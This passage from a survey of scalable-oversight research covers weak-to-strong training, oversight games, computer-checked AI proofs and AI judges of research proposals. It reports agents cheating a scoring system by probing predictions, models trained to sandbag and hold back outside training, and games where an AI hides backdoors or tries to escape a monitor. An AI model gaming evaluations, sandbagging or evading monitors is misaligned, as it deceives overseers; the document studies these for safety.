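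The June 2025 version of the proof defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and they joined as co-authors on the corrected version, dated July 2026.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of unstable arguments, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest taking them out of the debate. The debaters would write any mathematical subclaim as a proof that a computer can check, and the human judge would assess only claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

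## Strong models trained or watched by weaker ones

In a debate, the weaker judge still has to reach the right verdict. Another approach is to expect a weak supervisor to be wrong often, and to rely on the stronger system to work out what the supervisor meant. Researchers can't yet test this on a system far more capable than any person, so they use a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman system.

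### A small model in place of a person

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced this method at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They first trained a small language model on the correct answers to a task, making it a passable but fallible supervisor. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, which represents what the larger model could do on the task with good supervision.

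They measured success by the performance gap recovered,

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student is right 72 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, or 0.6 of the gap. A result of 1 means that the student matches the ceiling model despite its supervisor's mistakes, and 0 means that it is no better than its supervisor. A result below 0 means that the student is less accurate than its supervisor. Any result above 0 is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

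Unlike sandwiching, this needs no human participants, so researchers can run many experiments quickly on any task with known answers.

### Results by task

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. They tried the models on 22 sets of language questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense, on chess puzzles in which the model has to find the best move, and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

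| Task | Gap recovered | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | 20% to over 50% | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | About 0 to over 40% | Fell |
| Predicting which answer people prefer | About 10%, rarely over 20% | Stayed low |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, which is surprising because their training rewarded them only for agreeing with the supervisor. But the bottom row matters most for overseeing AI, because RLHF uses a reward model to represent human judgement. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models.

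They improved the results with a different method for each task. On the language questions, they also rewarded the student during training for being confident in its own answer, even when the supervisor disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. It slightly worsened results when the student was only a little larger than the supervisor.

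Training in stages helped in chess, where small differences in size between supervisor and student worked better than large ones. The supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which trained a larger one, and so on up to the student. This helped little with language questions and not at all with predicting preferences. For preferences, the most useful step was to train the student on the chatbot conversations without ratings before training it on the supervisor's labels, which added 10 to 20 percentage points.

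### Why a student can beat its teacher

The usual explanation is that the student already has the concept, and the labels only have to identify it. Suppose a supervisor sorts 1,000 film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and gets 800 right. A large language model can already tell the two apart, but it has to learn from the labels that the supervisor wants the reviews sorted this way and not, say, by length. Sorting by favourability matches 800 of the labels and sorting by length perhaps 500, so the labels are easily good enough to show which one is wanted. The student can then correctly sort the 200 reviews that the supervisor got wrong.

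This works well if the supervisor's mistakes are scattered at random. But if the supervisor is wrong about those 200 reviews because they are sarcastic, a different rule, "sounds favourable to someone who misses sarcasm", matches all 1,000 labels. Training rewards a student that can learn this rule for using it, and the more the student trains, the more likely it is to use it.

Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the examples once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but identifying that moment requires the correct answers.

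Theoretical work supports the idea that more labels can do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that an intermediate number of labels works best in a simple mathematical model of a teacher and student. It also cites large experiments on language models in which adding labels eventually removed the student's advantage. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, under its own assumptions, a student trained on weak labels won't in general converge on the truth, however many labels it gets.

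Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This was surprising, because larger students should have been better at copying. Burns and colleagues suggest that a small model's mistakes may be hard for a large one to learn.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at where the gains come from, using 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks. On average, the student scored 75.1 per cent before training and 82.5 per cent afterwards. Its supervisor scored 79.2 per cent and the ceiling model 86.3 per cent, so the student recovered a bit under half the gap between them.

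On the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, students were right 71.9 per cent of the time. They can't have learned those answers from the supervisor, which supports the usual explanation that weak supervision draws out what the student already knows. But students were also right on 42.2 per cent of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The supervisor seems to have taught them something there, so weak supervision can do more than draw out existing knowledge.

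Students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the gap in ability between the two models. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes. If that continues, each generation of models will be less useful for training the next and less likely to detect its errors.

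### Unfamiliar work and doubtful labels

In those experiments, the supervisor had trained on the same kind of material it later labelled. People overseeing a superhuman system would often have to judge work unlike anything they had seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs damaged in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor.

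Their remedy uses several supervisors. The student starts with the examples all the supervisors agree on, and the training program then adjusts how much weight each supervisor gets. In most cases, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the most weight, although the program had no information about which one that was. This should help when only some of the supervisors can handle the new material. If they all make the same mistakes, the examples they agree on will include wrong answers from the start.

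Another option is to discard doubtful labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from a supervisor's internal activations whether its answer was right, then trained the student only on the answers rated most likely to be right. On general knowledge questions, this was as good as training on the correct answers for five of eight students, better for one and worse for two. In mathematics, a supervisor that could solve only 4 per cent of the test problems helped to raise a student's score from 10.9 to 22.0 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent for training on the correct answers.

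These results also reveal a weakness in the performance gap recovered as a measure. On the general knowledge test, the largest student scored 79.4 per cent before any training, its supervisor scored 52.6 and the ceiling model scored 87.0. By Burns's formula, the student had already recovered 0.78 of the gap without supervision. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure gains from the untrained student's score. On their measure, training on a random selection of the supervisor's labels achieved 87 per cent of the possible gain, and training on the trusted labels achieved all of it.

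Their method needs some questions with known answers to train the network that decides which labels to trust. These can come from an easier or better-studied set, but they must have the same form as the questions being labeled, and a network trained on multiple-choice questions did worse on chess. Nobody can read a human supervisor's activations, so with people the network would have to rely on something like stated confidence. Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that models, at least, can be confident in wrong answers on complex tasks.

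### AI agents that search for better methods

In 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to its own models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong student on weak labels. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task on which Burns's students had done worst. The supervisor had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the student had four billion. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000.

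Most of the methods were simple, but the researchers describe a few as alien. One of these recovered 0.75 of the gap. It keeps the half of the examples whose labels best match the student's representation of which examples are alike. If the supervisor labels an answer good but labels the answers that the student represents as most similar to it bad, the first label is suspect.

The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and tune their methods to the test. They also found ways to cheat, such as changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. When the researchers tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming questions, the best one worked on both, but the other failed on programming. They then tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's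 real training system, and it gained half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they hadn't drawn out enough of the model's knowledge, and that the method may be sound.

A harder problem is that the agents needed a score computed from the correct answers, so they could search for methods only on tasks where somebody already knew those answers. On the tasks that weak-to-strong training is meant for, people would have to trust that the methods still worked.

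### Whether a small model is a fair stand-in

Burns and colleagues list two ways their experiments may be too easy. One is that a small model's mistakes are unfamiliar to a large model and hard for it to copy, whereas future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will be very good at predicting what people think. In the film example, the superhuman student could predict exactly which reviews a person would misread. The easiest thing for it to learn might then be to give the answer a person would give.

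The other is that the larger models had learned from text in which people discuss, often correctly, the subjects of the tests, such as elementary science. The labels could pick out a concept the models had already learned because people had written about it. If a system works out something that no person understands, there may be no such text, and its knowledge could be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues began to explore this with images. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a stronger model that had learned from images without any labels, and the student still did much better than its supervisor. But people can recognise the objects in photographs, so this experiment doesn't test knowledge that nobody has.

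If student models learn more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own, a person may be a better teacher than a small model with the same accuracy, because Shi and colleagues found that people and models partly go wrong on different questions. But people may not have much to teach. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the items, and combining their judgements added 0.4 points to the AI's score.

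Burns and colleagues suggested checking the analogy with real people, for instance by having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did something close to this with adults, on a task that models do much better than people. The task was to say which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. Five people were right 60 per cent of the time. A model shown correctly labelled examples was right 80 per cent of the time, but it fell well short of that when shown the people's labels instead, so the human labels failed to bring out an ability the model had. The test was harsh, because there were only 48 human labels and they were barely better than guesses.

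The same model also reached 80 per cent without external labels. It searched for a set of labels that were consistent with one another and each predictable from the rest, then learned from those. The researchers used a version of this method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored this assistant about level with one trained on human labels, higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

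The researchers also built a task to show where the method fails. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model to work out which poems were better. It did no better than chance, because it could not have inferred this preference from the poems. A model can apply a standard it already has more consistently than people do, but people still have to tell it when they want a different one.

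All these students were doing their best, but a system that knew more than its supervisors could choose not to. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* describes a test with models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide their ability in mathematics, science and programming. Weak supervision could reliably restore the models' full performance if the researchers combined imitation of the supervisor's answers with reinforcement learning. According to the summary published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, and imitation alone wasn't enough when the supervisor was much weaker. The combination also worked only if the model couldn't tell training from real use, because otherwise it could work hard in training and hold back again afterwards.

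### Four games between an overseer and its opponent

A supervisor can also watch a stronger system without training it, and here too the system may be working against the supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) used four games between language models to measure how an overseer's chance of winning changes as the overseer and its opponent become more capable.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one secret killer among them by discussing and voting, while the killer removes a player every night. In debate, the overseer is the judge and the opponents are the debaters. In the code game, the opponent hides a malfunction in a working program, and the overseer has to say whether the program is safe. In the wargame, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape and a monitor tries to stop it, while a third model narrates.

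Each model played both roles against the others, and from the results Engels and colleagues calculated two Elo ratings for it in every game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They then compared these with the model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena. (That rating comes from people's votes, so it partly measures what people like.)

The researchers expected that as a model's general ability increased, its skill at each game would stay flat at first, then rise, then level off. They saw this full pattern in a much simpler game, in which two players count to 21 in steps of one to four and whoever says "21" wins. Weak models play it badly, but a better one may discover that saying 1, 6, 11 and 16 guarantees a win, after which there is nothing left to learn. In the four oversight games, the models showed only parts of the pattern.

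| Game | As models became more capable | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improved, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | Both improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Monitors improved, escaping AIs did not | 9.4% |

The last column is the estimated chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. Debate has the highest rate, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50 per cent, so the debate result is no more encouraging than the others.

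Engels and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines to estimate these percentages for a 400-point gap, because the 14 models' ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. They also assumed that skill never levels off, though they expected it to. The percentages are therefore rough, and they describe models that were already ordinary in early 2025.

The steep line for attackers in the code game is also less alarming than it looks, because more capable attackers were more likely to write a malfunction that worked but no better at hiding it from the overseer. On the other hand, many of the hidden malfunctions would have been obvious to a person, and real attacks can be spread over many files.

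### Nested oversight

If overseeing a much stronger model in one step usually fails, several smaller steps might work better. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee a still stronger one, until the chain reaches the system people care about. Burns's staged training in chess uses the same idea.

Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Take the simplest case that Engels and colleagues analyse, in which skill at overseeing and skill at evading oversight both rise point for point with general ability. Let *D* be the whole gap in general ability, *n* the number of equal steps, and *a* the overseer's advantage in rating over an opponent of the same general ability. The chance that the whole chain holds is

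[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*.

Suppose the gap is 800 points and the game favours the overseer by 400. Oversight succeeds 9 per cent of the time with one step, 25 per cent with two and 33 per cent with four. With eight steps the chance falls to 27 per cent, because each extra step is another opportunity to fail. If the game favours neither side, one step succeeds about 1 per cent of the time and adding steps lowers the chance further. A chain therefore helps only when overseeing is easier than evading oversight, which is why Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage.

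Multiplying the chances also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, but one compromised model in the chain might approve every model above it. The games test something easier than the chain requires, because villagers win at Mafia just by identifying the killer. In nested oversight, each model has to become trustworthy before it can oversee the next, and Engels and colleagues did not test that.

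They also point out that people would have to repeat the process for as long as they kept building or running such systems. If every round had a 99 per cent chance of success and a single failure were permanent, the chance of having failed would reach 50 per cent after 69 rounds.

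## The Riemann hypothesis proof, checked by a computer

A chain of overseers is worth building only if people have no simpler way to check the strongest system's work. In mathematics they often do, because an ordinary computer program can check a proof written out in enough detail. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found jointly with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines long and came without a paper. By the next day, specialists had certified it as correct, although nobody had read it.

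The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians have a standard way of extending the zeta function to all complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) except 1. Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at points whose real part is exactly ½. These zeros control how far the count of prime numbers can stray from the usual estimate. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow from it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

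### How Lean checks a proof

The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A theorem in Lean consists of a statement, in a form exact enough to leave nothing to interpretation, and a proof. Here is a complete one, for a multiplication that a child could check:

```
theorem factors : 83 * 97 = 8051 := by rfl
```

`factors` is only a name. The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof is `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which makes Lean compute both sides and check that they are equal. If the statement contained 8061, Lean would reject the proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025), an introduction to Lean for programmers, explains that an author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean will then accept any statement, so anyone who receives a proof from a stranger has to check that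 it doesn't rely on `sorry`.

Lean reduces any proof to elementary steps, and a component called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The result doesn't depend on what a step is for or whether a professor or an AI model wrote it, and a longer proof only takes longer to check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program checked the proof's nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and that another took just under 28 minutes. In ordinary prose, the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The gap between how hard a proof is to find and how hard it is to check is about as wide here as it has ever been.

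On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page draft proof that people could read, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. It did worse than the computer-checked proof. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, as Torres describes, and Masullo considers it far from ready.

### Whether the statement means what it should

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Does the code prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's developers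 and users answered all four in the proof's favour.

Compiling takes no judgement, and dozens of people did it and got the same result, but it requires a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier proof of 13 million lines, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to vouch for anything until the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

People who know the subject have to check the formal statement of the hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and fits on one line. Under it, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½, which Lean writes as `s.re = 1 / 2`. Lean can confirm that somebody has proved this line, but it can't establish whether the line is the one they intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean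 Proof* warns. To judge that, people have to read the line and the definition behind every term in it, including the zeta function.

The zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a placeholder there. The condition that *s* is not 1 keeps this placeholder from affecting the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, points out that the first version of the statement would have been trivially false if the placeholder had been zero. The number 1 would then have counted as a zero with a real part of 1, and anyone could have "disproved the Riemann hypothesis" in a few lines, with a valid proof that had nothing to do with primes.

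A bad definition can also make a hard theorem easy to prove. The sum above settles on a value only where the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and it is never zero there. Suppose somebody defined the function by the sum in that region, put in 1 as a placeholder everywhere else, and forgot to replace it. The statement that every zero has a real part of ½ would then be true simply because the function had no zeros. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of this statement under the name `RiemannHypothesis`.

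Two things protected Alpöge's proof from this. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write the statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities also put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and ran two programs to confirm that it exactly matched the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines. Without this check, a new definition in the code could have changed the theorem's meaning unnoticed.

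With other theorems, it is harder to make sure that the Lean code states the right result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but readers can easily mistake "comes with a Lean proof" for "proved in Lean". Another company, Axiom, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Just stating that theorem takes about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the most complicated groups. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) favours a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warns that a poor one would probably do lasting damage. Wrong definitions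 could do such damage, since every later proof that used them would inherit the mistake.

### Whether the checker is right

People also had to check what the proof assumed. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof, so an AI system could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list also shows any use of `sorry`. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found only Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics uses routinely.

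The kernel is more troublesome because it is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly out-of-date copy of nanoda, the main independent checker. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the invalid proof passed because of two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Nanoda's bug was already fixed in the current version, and Lean's developers had a fix for theirs an hour after someone reported it.

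Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the value of a second checker. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura, who created Lean, gave some examples. A search with a specialised AI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught them all. But these mistakes were found by people looking for bugs, and no false theorem had relied on them.

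By November there was also con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote both the program and that proof, under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. So one of the main checkers of Claude's Riemann proof was Claude's own work. Lean's official kernel, the component people were worried about, had checked con-leche's own proof, so trusting con-leche still meant trusting that kernel. This would have mattered a lot if con-leche had been the only checker, but programs by other people, in several programming languages, also accepted the Riemann proof. A false proof would have had to get past all of them.

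Researchers can also test the checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena runs them on invalid proofs, much as OpenAI tested CriticGPT on bugs people inserted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The Lean Language Reference still groups unreviewed AI proofs with malicious ones and recommends its strictest checks for them, which seems sensible when a check can take only minutes.

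Williams writes that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right. It could also fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis if number theorists had misread Mathlib's one-line statement of it, but this is even harder to believe.

### The Yang–Mills committee

For some theorems, it takes specialists to assess even the formal statement. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof, also computer-checked, that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In its pure form, the theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The result is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts examined the proof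 and accepted it in November.

Five readers could add little by checking the steps, because a computer had already done so. But physicists used this theory for decades without a rigorous definition of it, so the value of a proof that it "exists" depends on which conditions the theory has to meet. A theory in which particles never affect one another can satisfy many of the usual conditions, but nobody would call that a solution. An expert has to decide whether the conditions in the formal statement match the original problem. Acceptance by a committee is better evidence of this than another run of the kernel.

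In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the experts Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that the earlier human work on which the proof rests had not received proper credit, something no proof checker tests for.

### Whether a proof that nobody understands is enough

Some mathematicians think correctness is the wrong goal. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. They also argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

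The Riemann proof fits this description rather well. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between old kinds. If the proof contains either, the kernel's check doesn't reveal what it is. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with help from several AI models, and by 22 November the draft was 265 pages long. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims but doesn't fully prove any of them.

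By contrast, Thomas Hales, in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), cares most that mathematics is consistent and that science can rely on it. He has worked for that reliability before, since the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. On this view, the Riemann proof was valuable as soon as the checks finished, because every result that had been proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis then held unconditionally, whether or not anyone could explain why the hypothesis is true.

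On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof, at about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that the short version proves the same statements and that six kernels accept it. People who want to understand the argument can keep simplifying it and use a computer to check after every change whether the proof is still valid.

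The medallists are still right that 76,000 lines of Lean are not an explanation, and a company that wants only the headline has no reason to write one. But they are objecting to the standard, which is no reason to doubt that the proof was checked correctly.

### From proofs to software

People accepted the Riemann proof after judging one line and the definitions behind it, while programs checked the other 17 million lines. If the line is right and the checkers are sound, it doesn't matter how much better Claude is at mathematics than its judges, or whether it was trying to mislead them. Methods that depend on a weaker judge's verdict about the work can't offer this protection. But somebody has to write down beforehand exactly what would count as success. For software, this description is called a specification.

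Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover every input the specification allows. Such proofs used to take a lot of work. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. For some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

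The proofs cover one library, written for a type of processor called RISC-V. They show that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error, as long as the programs do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. This matters because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it doesn't show that the software is secure. The proofs don't rule out problems with larger inputs or with programs that do several things at once, and the library could still return wrong answers without crashing.

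A program that has been proved correct can still have bugs in whatever the proof leaves out. In a forum thread started by bumbledraven (2026), a commenter discusses a program with a correctness proof in Lean. A researcher had found two bugs around it. One could be used to make the program stop responding, which nobody had specified shouldn't happen. The other was in the runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run, which the proof assumed to be correct.

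A useless program can also meet its specification. An obvious requirement for a file compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies this. Most people would notice that the specification doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. But a specification for a large system may have hundreds of requirements, and then finding a missing one is as hard as reviewing code.

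This limits how useful the method is for oversight. It helps most when the specification is much shorter and easier to judge than the work, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Programmers can state exactly that a program has no memory errors, but nobody knows how to state, in Lean or any other language, that a summary leaves out nothing important or that a medical plan is the best one for the patient.

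## Judging which research is worth doing

Nobody can write a specification for worthwhile research either. A laboratory with ten plausible proposals and money for two has to choose before anyone knows how the experiments will turn out. AI agents now run many of the experiments, but people still seem to make this choice. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI laboratories let agents set research agendas or decide budgets.

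### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same research proposals as AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that the testers of a monitoring system had not thought of. One of the proposals for answering it was to measure whether a model attacks more successfully when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

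Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question. They first scored alone, spending about six minutes on each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

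The estimate of how well another expert would do comes from the scores of the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first one. These scores agreed with the answer key 77 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent of the time on the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the AI models, at 60 per cent, and the worst scored about 41. Someone who guessed on 92 pairs would usually get between 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing and the others were not measurably better. (A judge that was reliably wrong would be as useful as one that was reliably right, but on so few pairs a score of 41 per cent could easily be bad luck.)

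Some of the models' failures look like plain defects. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If its overall score was calculated in the same way, it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals came from the same question.

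*SoundnessBench* (2026) found another kind of instability, in judgements of whether a research proposal is methodologically sound. With an ordinary prompt, the model Qwen3.5-27B recognised 37 per cent of the proposals that experts considered weak and 92 per cent of those they considered strong. When told to be harsh, it recognised 92 per cent of the weak proposals and 30 per cent of the strong ones. The average of the two figures fell only from 64 to 61 per cent, so the harsh prompt made the model more severe but hardly changed how well it told good proposals from bad.

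### When experts hardly agree

The 77 per cent figure applies only to pairs about which somebody felt strongly. When Baig and colleagues counted all the researchers' first scores, whatever their confidence, one researcher's preference matched another's 53 per cent of the time. That is close to chance, so for most pairs of proposals there was no expert consensus for a model to match.

Discussion alone did not resolve this. Afterwards, agreement with researchers outside the conversation was 49 per cent overall, and it rose to 68 per cent only among the strongly confident. Recordings of the discussions suggest why. In 17 per cent of the disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. But in 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21 per cent they weighted importance, novelty and the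 chance of success differently. These differences can remain even when both people understand the proposal perfectly.

The 92 pairs are therefore the easy cases. A funder's hardest decisions are between proposals of similar quality, and TASTE has no answer key for those because the experts could not supply one.

### Comparing an AI judge with people who disagree

Disagreement among people also makes it easy to overrate an AI judge. Researchers often treat the median of several people's ratings as the correct answer, then compare how closely the AI agrees with it with how closely the people agree with one another. But a median cancels out much of each person's error, so it is easier to agree with than one person's rating.

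Suppose that each rating is the true quality of the work plus a random error, and that errors vary as much as quality does. The correlation between two people's ratings is then 0.50. The correlation between one person's ratings and the average of five others' is

1 / √(2 × 1.2) ≈ 0.65.

An AI judge whose ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with the panel's average would score lower than a person measured the same way. The AI would appear to beat people if its score were compared with the correlation of 0.50 between one person's ratings and another's.

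He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made this correction for AI judges of code summaries, notes describing changes to a program, and the readability of code. They left out each human rater in turn and compared that person with the median of the rest. The best AI judges from the original studies all fell below this matched human baseline overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges.

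AI judges had looked particularly good on the items that people disputed most, partly because of how researchers pick those items. An item counts as disputed because somebody gave it an unusual rating, so people's agreement on such items is bound to be low, while the AI's rating plays no part in the selection. He et al. tested this by putting a person in the AI's place and choosing the disputed items from the other people's ratings. On the disputed code summaries, this person showed the same kind of advantage as GPT-4-turbo in judging whether the content was adequate. On the notes about changes, the same test reduced GPT-4's apparent advantage in judging how well a note explained its change.

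TASTE avoids the problem with medians because it scored the models and the other researchers against the same answer keys, each from a single person. But even a fair comparison like this measures only how well a judge agrees with people.

### What a better judge would score

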